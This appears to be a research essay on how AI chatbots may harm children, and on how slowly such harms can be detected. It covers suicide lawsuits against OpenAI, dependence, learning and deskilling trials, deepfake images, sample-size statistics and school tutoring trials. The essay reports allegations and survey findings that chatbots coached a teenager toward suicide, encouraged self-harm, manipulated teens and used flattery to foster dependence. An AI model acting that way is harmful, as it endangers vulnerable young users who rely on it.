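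Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in the spring of 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT cut him off from the people he loved and coached him towards suicide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

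In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' case against OpenAI with eleven others, over the family's objection, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father says ChatGPT led the boy to believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. Other plaintiffs are relatives of adults, such as Zane Shamblin, who was 23.

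The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, OpenAI could be liable for a defect even without having been careless. Either way, the families must show that the chatbot contributed to the deaths. According to a legal review on Mondaq, causation is central to such cases, and the court had not yet resolved it in the Raine case.

### What a lawsuit can show about cause

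In California, a family suing over a child's suicide has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what the chatbot said and when, for example that it offered a crisis line one day and discussed a suicide plan the next. But they can't establish what the child would have done without ever using the app.

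OpenAI's two arguments in the Raine case are relevant but not decisive. An earlier history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out the chatbot as a contributor, because a teenager who already has such thoughts is more likely to be injured by a bad answer. The number of times the chatbot recommended help does not rule it out either, because it could have undermined that advice in between. Jiao and colleagues classify Setzer's death as a case of overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, but they stress that their method records which failures accompany a harm and does not establish cause.

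Coincidence also makes the deaths hard to interpret. More than a thousand Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, according to national death records, and about two-thirds of teenagers have used a chatbot. Hundreds of those who die would therefore have used one even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Chatbots might also prevent some deaths, which would not show up in lawsuits. To find the net effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or see whether suicide attempts change when a company changes a safeguard.

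The newest government lawsuits, which eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, may do little to show whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. A state could probably win on that charge without proving causation.

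A suicidal crisis is usually temporary. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm*, reviewed studies of people who had harmed themselves and estimated that about 7% died by suicide over the following nine years or more. Most people can therefore recover if they survive the crisis, so a chatbot's behaviour during it matters a great deal.

Families who win or settle may also receive little money. Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Families with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company may have to compete with its other creditors. This illustrates Guerreiro and colleagues' point that limited liability caps what a company can lose.

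### Whether emotional dependence fades

In filings in San Francisco Superior Court, the families' lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. They cite its memory for intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery and constant availability. The best-known experiment on such dependence included only adults.

In the trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used ChatGPT in one of three ways (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice) and talked about one of three subjects (personal matters, impersonal tasks or anything they liked). Participants were supposed to use it for at least five minutes a day.

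By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with other people. Differences between the assigned groups were small and inconsistent. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

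Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made people less lonely. The trial also ended when the assigned use did, so it did not measure whether dependence faded afterwards.

Evidence on minors also suggests that distress can come before dependence on AI. Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice for *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (2024). The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence in the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This is somewhat reassuring about the average child, although "AI" covered much more than companions, and such a survey could easily miss a small group who got much worse.

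The 2026 research on minors consists largely of surveys, interviews and incident reports. It describes how attached some teenagers feel to chatbots, but no published study appears to have measured children's dependence on a chatbot both before and after they stopped using it.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was a good opportunity to study recovery. Researchers could have surveyed willing users beforehand and followed them for a year. The study of Reddit forums by Do and colleagues shows distress immediately after companies changed or closed AI companions, but forums are a poor place to look for recovery because people who feel better often stop posting.

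Research on video games gives some idea of how widely the answer could vary. *Pathological Video Game Use Among Youths* (Gentile, Choo and colleagues, 2011) followed about 3,000 children in Singapore and found that 84% of those with pathological habits still had them two years later. In *Longitudinal Patterns of Problematic Computer Game Use Among Adolescents and Adults* (Scharkow, Festl and Quandt, 2014), fewer than 1% of the whole sample of German players had a persistent problem over two years. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers only children who started with a problem, but the German study suggests that many people grow out of it. Neither result can be assumed to hold for chatbots.

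### Learning less with a chatbot

Trials in schools provide stronger evidence of harm, though mostly over short periods. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best known of these trials, in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then sat an exam without help.

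The researchers assigned classes at random to one of three kinds of practice:

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | – | – |
| A standard chatbot based on GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| A GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to guide students without revealing the answer. The standard chatbot had neither the solutions nor the list and often got the problems wrong, but students still tended to ask it for solutions. The 17% drop was a loss of about five marks out of 100. The tutor's result suggests that design can prevent most of this harm. However, students who used the tutor did much better in practice but learned no more than those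 with books.

Each exam took place right after the practice, so the result shows that students learned less that day, but not that they were still behind in June. A student who had copied the answers could presumably have caught up by redoing the exercises.

Newer experiments have used longer delays before testing, but not much longer. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) tested 405 English pupils, aged 14 and 15, three days after they had studied two history texts. Pupils understood and remembered a text better if they had taken notes, with or without a chatbot, than if they had only used the chatbot. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 Brazilian undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5%, against 68.5% for those who had studied without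 it.

An effect still visible after six weeks is more worrying than one measured the same afternoon, but nobody in these trials tried to repair the damage. To learn whether a gap is permanent, researchers would have to teach both groups normally for a year without the chatbot and then compare them again. Other trials have found that well-designed AI tutors improve learning, so a long study could also find lasting benefits.

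### A skill lost and a skill never formed

Williams and Scurrell distinguish skills a person is still acquiring from skills already consolidated. They note that research on handing tasks to machines has established the mechanism in adults but has not extended it to people still learning the skill. The two situations also differ in how much a person can recover.

Experienced doctors may lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop. It also did not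 test whether the doctors improved after a few months without AI. If the doctors did lose skill, they at least had an earlier level to return to, and people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it.

A child who has never learned to plan an essay has no earlier level of skill to return to. The gap is also harder to notice because there is no drop in performance. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar effect in adult beginners. In the study, 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a quiz about the tool soon afterwards, while those who could not scored 67%. The AI users had gained less skill, though they had not lost any.

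Adults can learn most school skills, including reading and algebra, though it takes time they may not have. Childhood gaps are hard to close because lessons build on one another. A pupil who did not learn fractions in one year will struggle with equations two years later, even if the chatbot is no longer in use.

Andrabi, Daniels and Das (2021), in *Human Capital Accumulation and Disasters*, surveyed families in Pakistan four years after the 2005 earthquake. Households near the fault line had recovered financially and schools had reopened, but children there still scored significantly worse on tests than children who lived further away. Children whose mothers had finished primary school had no such gap. An earthquake disrupts a child's life far more than a homework chatbot does, so the size of the effect does not apply to chatbots. But the study is evidence that children do not always catch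 up on missed learning, and that help at home may protect them.

### Whether some ages are more sensitive

A harm might also last longer if it comes at a particular age. The most cited evidence is about social media. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski and colleagues used British surveys of 84,011 people aged 10 to 80 and followed 17,409 of those aged 10 to 21 over time. Girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both sexes at around 19 reported lower life satisfaction a year after using social media more than was usual for them.

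The average effects were small. In an earlier study of more than 350,000 adolescents, *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The 2022 study relied on people's own estimates of their use and was not an experiment. Lower life satisfaction also predicted more social media use a year later, and this link did not depend on age.

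Later research has produced mixed results. Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years. They found no evidence that time on social media led to later symptoms of anxiety or depression in girls or boys, even though their sample included girls at the ages that Orben and colleagues had identified.

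These studies measure effects over one year at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether harm is permanent. Biologists normally call an age sensitive only if experience at that age has a lasting effect. *A Critical Period for Social Isolation in the Rat* (Einon and Morgan, 1977) found such an effect. Young rats kept alone during a few weeks before adolescence still behaved abnormally after they rejoined other rats, whereas those isolated at other ages largely recovered. The comparison with teenagers who use companion chatbots is remote, because they still see people at school and at home. But the finding is a reason to measure whether chatbots replace time with friends, not just how many hours children spend on them.

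The specific ages found for social media probably do not apply to chatbots. Social media exposes a 12-year-old girl to her classmates' opinions and to photographs of more popular girls, and a private chatbot does not. A chatbot's risks may be greater when teenagers first want a romantic relationship or when they move away from home. The ages of the teenagers in the lawsuits do not show which ages are most at risk, because nobody has published comparable rates for users of other ages.

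The risk from chatbots may also rise and fall within adolescence. If it does, a rule that admits everyone at 13 could expose some children when their risk is highest, and one that waits until 18 could admit them just before another period of higher risk. Researchers could test this by following chatbot users of several ages for a few years.

### Sexual images after they have circulated

The harm from a faked nude is unusual among these harms because a victim can sometimes remove its cause. Jiao and colleagues classify it as a harm of representation and dignity, because it lies in how other people see the child. To end it completely, somebody would have to find every copy, including those on private phones.

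Even a high rate of deletion may not be enough, because one remaining copy can start an image circulating again years later. Suppose 30 classmates have saved an image, and each independently has a 95% chance of deleting it when a teacher tells them to. The chance that every copy is deleted is about 21%. If each classmate has a 99% chance of deleting it, that rises to about 74%.

Large platforms look for copies by computing a digital fingerprint of a known image and comparing it with the fingerprints of other files. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a free service called Take It Down that creates the fingerprint on the young person's device, so the victim does not have to send the picture to anyone. Participating companies can then search for matches on public or unencrypted services, but not in encrypted messages, such as those in the WhatsApp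 groups where the Almendralejo images spread. Cropping or editing a picture can also prevent a match.

Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required many platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims who know where an image is. It does not help with images in most private messages or on foreign websites that ignore American law, and the 48 hours begin only when the victim asks.

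Fakes pose a difficulty that real photographs do not, because anyone who still has an ordinary picture of the girl can make another fake with a new fingerprint. Jiao and colleagues therefore want image generators to verify that a person has consented to being depicted, which would prevent the fake from being made.

The distress can last too, although the best evidence comes from victims of worse crimes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Survivors' Survey* (2017) questioned 150 adults whose childhood sexual abuse had been recorded. Nearly 70% constantly worried about being recognised by someone who had seen the images. Those adults had also suffered the abuse itself, so the figure may be much too high for victims of fakes. On the other hand, a girl whose classmates have seen a fake of her already knows that people recognise her in it.

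### How strong the evidence is for each harm

| Harm | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that it lasts | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Several users have died after long conversations; no court has decided that a chatbot was a cause | Certain | Suicide attempts among users and similar non-users, or before and after a change in safeguards |
| Emotional dependence | Moderate: surveys and personal accounts, with cause and effect hard to separate | None either way for minors | Dependence and time with friends, a month and a year after use stops |
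| A skill never formed | Good for short periods: randomised trials, including two in secondary schools | Weak: up to 45 days, in undergraduates | Unaided tests after a further year of ordinary teaching |
| A skill lost | Limited: one observational study of doctors | None | Performance after several months without AI |
| Greater harm at certain ages | Mixed for social media, absent for chatbots | None for chatbots; social media studies mostly look one year ahead | The same measures in chatbot users of different ages, repeated over several years |
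| Circulated sexual images | Strong: court cases and surveys of victims | Strong for the copies, weaker for distress caused by fakes | How victims of fakes are doing years later, and how often the images reappear |

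## Whether harm would be noticed in time

A company can withdraw a harmful product only after somebody recognises the harm. In the two-period example, a harm that nobody noticed left users as badly off as adoption they could not reverse. More people are also injured the longer detection takes. Suppose a product with 10 million users injures 1 in 1,000 of them each year. If the company finds out after six months, about 5,000 people will have been injured, compared with about 50,000 if it takes five years.

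Some faults appear quickly. For example, testers needed only a few long conversations to find what was wrong with the Kumma bear. Harms that affect few users or build up over years are much harder to notice.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose 3,000 teenagers try a chatbot for a month and none comes to serious harm. The true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases of serious harm among 10 million users. At that risk, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 people is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and statisticians conventionally rule out only risks for which that chance is below 5%.

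Under the rule of three, if *n* people show no case, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) described the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their own operations. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) rephrase it to say that after no cases among *n* patients, three cases among the next *n* would be quite possible.

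The rule assumes that the testers would have seen every case. In Common Sense Media's survey, only a third of children who had come across something inappropriate on a chatbot told a trusted adult. If testers learn of only a third of injuries, a clean record among 3,000 users is compatible with a risk of 3 in 1,000. The record also gives no upper limit on the risk of harm that begins after the month ends.

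### How many people it takes to see a doubling

Most harms that worry parents also happen to children who never use AI, so researchers have to show that users suffer them more often. Let *p*₀ be the rate without the product and *p*₁ the rate with it. ADVAC's *Determining the size of a vaccine trial* (2013), a lecture on trial design, gives the random error in the difference between two groups of *n* people, from which the required size follows:

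*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that chance alone would produce a "significant" difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a harm that doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000:

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

Each group needs about 235,000 people, and the conclusion would depend on roughly 47 cases in one group and 24 in the other. The same formula gives the other rows below.

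| Rate without the product | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 430 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 784,000 |

Suicide is rarer still. About 1 in 20,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, so a one-year study would need about 470,000 teenagers in each group to detect a doubling of that rate.

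Drug regulators face the same problem. A side effect counts as "rare" on a drug label if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, according to *Power for rare events*. Sato, Kawazoe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparison design and evaluation power in cohort and self-controlled case series designs* that vaccine trials typically enrol a few thousand to 10,000 people, while safety studies after approval may look for a few cases per 100,000. Regulators therefore expect to learn about some side effects only once a vaccine is in general use.

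Harm to a vulnerable minority is even easier to miss. If a chatbot doubles a 1-in-10,000 risk for only 5% of its users, the average risk rises from 1 to 1.05 in 10,000. A study of all users would need about 64 million people in each group to detect that rise, which is more than the number of teenagers in the United States. If researchers knew who the vulnerable users were and studied only them, they would again need only 235,000 per group.

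### Diethylstilbestrol and a delay of twenty years

From about 1940, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. A trial in the early 1950s found that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. The trial followed pregnancies, and nobody was checking whether the children became ill two decades later.

In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES early in pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 comparison women. The patients were born between 1946 and 1951, so it took about 20 years to discover the cause. That November the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Later research put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters.

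Eight patients were enough to reveal the harm from DES because their cancer was so unusual in young women. The harms people fear from chatbots, such as loneliness, depression and poor writing, are already common among teenagers, so eight cases would not surprise a doctor. A chatbot could therefore cause far more cases than DES did without anyone suspecting it.

The Boston doctors also used a case-control study, a method that suits rare harms. They started with the patients and looked back for a cause, instead of following thousands of exposed daughters. Researchers could do the same with teenagers admitted to hospital after self-harm, comparing their earlier chatbot use with that of similar teenagers. They would need reliable records of that use, and the companies hold most of them.

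### What 1,331 public incidents reveal

Jiao and colleagues' October 2026 study is the largest collection of reported AI harms to children. They took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents from an OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC database and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They included an event if AI played a material part, a minor was among those affected and the report had enough detail to classify. The collection covers recommendation algorithms, robots and school surveillance as well as chatbots.

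Two researchers classified the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements. On a random sample of 150, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. By convention, firm conclusions require agreement above 0.80, so the counts are approximate, especially the counts of failures.

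| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and identity | 475 | Sexualised depiction (316), sexual exploitation (131) |
| Psychological | 409 | Compulsive use (79), self-harm (69), worsening health (66) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights or freedoms |
| Physical | 85 | Bodily injury |
| Privacy | 75 | Loss of privacy |
| Other, or too little detail to say | 152 | – |

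The researchers traced 779 incidents mainly to how people or institutions deployed the AI, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failure and 59 to data handling. The most common specific failure, with 398 incidents, was using AI in a way that broke expectations about matters such as age or supervision. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In another 146 incidents, the main failure was overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. A company that tested only whether its model gave correct answers would miss most of these problems.

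The ranking is a poor guide to which harms are most common because these incidents became public through journalists, courts, regulators and campaigners, who are more likely to hear of a faked nude or a death than of a child who gradually stops seeing friends. Jiao and colleagues stress this bias. They found no incidents of desensitisation or loss of creativity, both on their list of possible harms, but this is little evidence that AI never causes them.

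Even public and shocking harms mostly go unrecorded. The 316 recorded incidents of sexualised depiction accumulated over more than a decade, whereas UNICEF estimated that at least 1.2 million children in eleven countries were depicted in manipulated sexual images in a single year. One incident can have many victims, but not enough to explain that gap. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, especially for slow, private harms. A serious incident is better evidence that a danger exists, though it does not show how common it is.

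### Asking teenagers directly

Surveys can record experiences that never make the news. Hinduja and Patchin asked a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 harmful experiences with chatbots, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. Three in five had used a chatbot. The university's release says in one place that 47.1% of users reported at least one such experience, and in another that 47.1% of everyone surveyed did. Hinduja describes the figure as a share of users, which would make it about 28% of all teenagers.

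Nearly a third of the teenagers surveyed said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. For each of several dangerous behaviours, including illegal acts and self-harm, between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged it. Thirteen percent of American teenage users would be well over a million people, whereas Jiao and colleagues' worldwide collection has 69 incidents of self-harm. The 13-year-olds, the youngest surveyed, reported many of these experiences more often than older teenagers did.

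A teenager can report in a survey that a conversation felt manipulative, but not whether she would be less lonely if she had never used the chatbot. She may not notice that her writing has stopped improving. A few respondents who tick every box as a joke would also inflate all the survey's estimates, especially those for rare harms.

Question wording affects these figures too, as it did in the surveys of AI companions. In this survey, around 30% of all teenagers, or about half of those who used chatbots, had turned to one for emotional or mental health support, compared with 12% in Pew's survey.

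Surveys are still needed because much of this use is secret, and parents and doctors cannot link harm to chatbot use they don't know about. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice. UMass Chan Medical School cites a study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who used chatbots this way had told nobody.

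Researchers can avoid some problems of memory and wording by recording what young people type. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* analysed keystrokes and found that young people most often used AI as a tool, then to discuss violence and to engage in sexual or romantic role-play. They typed the most words when discussing violence and role-playing, and younger users did relatively more role-play than older ones. The sample may not be typical, and keystrokes don't show what the chatbot replied or what happened to the child afterwards.

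### What companies can see and outsiders cannot

A large AI company could fill two groups of 235,000 users each in a day. If it gave a new memory feature to a random half of its users and compared how often each half talked about self-harm, a large difference could only be due to the feature or chance. Outside researchers can rarely run an experiment of that size.

In October 2025, OpenAI published monitoring results estimating that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people. The estimate shows how many people in danger talk to the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot makes them safer. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened after the conversation, but a company does not usually see hospital records or school reports.

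Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 industry survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they used for accuracy, drift (a gradual change in how well a system performs) and misuse. Among small firms, the share was 9%. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that relying on complaints and individual serious incidents is unlikely to be enough to monitor generative AI in health, and that companies and clinics need to look for problems actively. It also warns that organisations keep their data separate, so each may see only a few cases of a problem they all share.

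Giving outside researchers access to company data would make it easier to notice harm in time, even when a company is reluctant to publish bad news about its own product. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it probably wouldn't cover a small companion app. A broader right of access would need strict limits, because the records include children's most private conversations. Researchers could work on a secure computer inside the company and take away only totals, or they could ask families to donate their own transcripts.

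### Monitoring and incident reports in medical AI

Medicine has a regulator and long experience of tracking side effects, yet only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

The figure appears to come from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which measured something narrower. The FDA's public summaries for 62 of 692 devices (9%) included a prospective study for the period after release. Some of the other companies may have had plans that the summaries left out, so 9% probably understates how many intended to monitor. About four in five summaries also did not give the ages of the people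 studied, a gap that matters for children.

Dolin and colleagues call current monitoring of medical AI manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose that a company measure a tool's performance at release, decide how large a drop would matter to patients, and test statistically whether performance has fallen by more than that. The company would also check separate groups of patients, since a good average can hide a decline in one of them. The proposal is for tools that predict or diagnose, where doctors eventually learn the right answer, although often late, and there is no such answer to compare with when an AI talks to a lonely teenager.

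American makers of medical devices must already report serious injuries and malfunctions. Draft FDA guidance from 2025 said they should also have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of injuries for only 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of such reports had many gaps and vague entries, and left out the most significant risks of AI. When software misses a tumour, the doctor may never suspect the software, because nothing visibly breaks.

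There is no general duty to report AI harms to children, according to Jiao and colleagues, who relied entirely on voluntary databases. They recommend building on the EU AI Act, which makes providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, and on the OECD's standard format for reports. Reports under both would need to include the child's age band and whether the child had used the system. But the Act's high-risk list does not include companion chatbots as a category, so the EU would also have to widen the reporting duty to cover them.

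Williams and Scurrell want regulators to add up minor reports, as epidemiologists do, instead of waiting for one serious case. Fifty complaints about children who cannot stop using the same app might justify an investigation even if no single complaint would. This method would miss harms that nobody connects with the app.

### Cohort studies and baselines for each age

A cohort study can detect harm even if nobody suspects the product. Researchers recruit a group, measure everyone's health, skills and friendships at intervals, and compare those who use the product with those who don't. In a study of 12,000 children, about the size of the American study of social media and depression, researchers could detect a rise in a common problem from 5% to a little over 6% if half the children used a chatbot. They would expect only about one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. Cohort studies are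 therefore suited to slow, common harms, while data from large companies are better for detecting rare ones.

Lonely children may also choose to use chatbots more, so researchers need measurements from before the first use. In the newest American survey, 36% of nine-year-olds had already used a chatbot. A cohort study that enrolls children at thirteen starts too late for most of them, and one that enrolls them at six or seven would be more likely to measure them before they first use a chatbot.

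Williams and Scurrell recommend a separate baseline for each stage of life. In their example, a sudden rise in session length could mean healthy interest in adults but dependence in adolescents. Also, if teenagers are a small share of users, a large change in their behaviour would hardly move the overall average.

Even a baseline for each age can mislead, because people of different ages also grew up at different times. Someone who is 13 in 2028 was about seven when ChatGPT appeared, whereas a 16-year-old was about ten. If the younger group has fewer friends, the reason could be their age or their earlier contact with AI. Researchers can separate the two by following children born in different years and comparing them at the same age.

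### Whether adults would reveal a harm of childhood

Releasing a product to adults first would expose many rare faults. If a million adults used a chatbot and careful monitoring found no cases of a particular sudden injury, the risk of that injury to adults would probably be below 3 in a million. The finding would apply to children only where results from adults can be soundly extrapolated to them, as with a system fault that affects users of any age.

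Studying more adult users would not reveal a harm that arises only while a person is growing up. Even lifelong monitoring of all the women who took DES could have missed the cancer that appeared in their daughters. Studying adults could similarly miss harm to teenagers whose social skills never form. Researchers quoted in Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) worry that chatbots could disrupt how teenagers learn to handle relationships, though they also think the technology could help emotional development.

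Releasing a product to adults first preserves a comparison group of children who have not used it, but that group is useful only if other children join a supervised study early. If the harm is common, the study need not be large. About 430 children with a companion chatbot and 430 without would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who withdraw from their friends. If a third of the families dropped out over five years, the researchers would need to start with about 650 children in each group.

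## What children lose by waiting

While researchers follow a few hundred children, the other children go without the product until the results are in. If it works, they miss its benefits in the meantime, much as sick children lost out when doctors had to guess their doses. Schools are a good place to measure this loss, because researchers can give an AI tutor to some pupils and not the rest, then later test both groups without it.

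*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) counted 52 studies published by June 2026 that could credibly show cause and effect, up from 20 nine months earlier. Most of the new ones tested university students. Only five tested tools for pupils in American schools.

### What trials in schools have found

Most of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil in the middle of the group ahead of about four more pupils in every hundred.

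| Trial | Pupils | Comparison group | Length | Effect | The adult's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | 759 tested, aged about 15 | No extra lessons | 6 weeks | +0.24 SD | A teacher set the opening prompt and kept pupils on task |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 enrolled, aged 13 and over | Ordinary maths lessons | 8 weeks | +0.26 SD | A teacher planned and led each lesson |
| England, maths | 165, aged 13 to 15 | Human tutors working alone | 7 weeks | 5.5 points more likely to solve a problem on the next topic | A tutor checked every message |
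| Tennessee, maths | Pupils in remedial sessions at 18 middle schools | Remedial sessions without the AI tutor | 2 years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year | Pupils worked in the school's existing sessions |
| United States, AI advice to tutors | 1,800 | Tutors without the advice | 2 months | About 4 points more likely to master a topic | A human tutor did the teaching |

The best-known result comes from Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank programme in which pairs of pupils used Microsoft Copilot in two 90-minute sessions a week after school. The comparison group had no sessions, so the effect combines the AI with up to 18 hours of extra English and a teacher's attention. Only 57% of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the programme. The effect stayed positive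 when the researchers corrected for this, and pupils in the programme also gained 0.21 SD on the school's own exam. But leaving out the largest school halved the effect on the overall score, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

De Simone and colleagues equate six weeks of the programme with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The figure is large partly because pupils in poorer countries tend to gain little on such tests in a year. It would be unwise to estimate the loss from a delay by multiplying this figure by the delay's length.

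*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that provides a fairer comparison. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their existing maths lessons, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google replaced the model partway through and the trial continued, so pupils used whatever version a school would have had at the time. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues for rapid randomised trials because the technology keeps changing while researchers study it.

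In the English trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), Google's LearnLM model drafted messages and 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced them. Pupils tutored this way solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone and 56.2% for pupils given written hints. The true difference between the two kinds of tutoring could be zero. The tutors found no harmful content and only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But they had to step in when the model kept asking probing questions of pupils who had lost patience, so the trial can't show how well LearnLM would have done alone.

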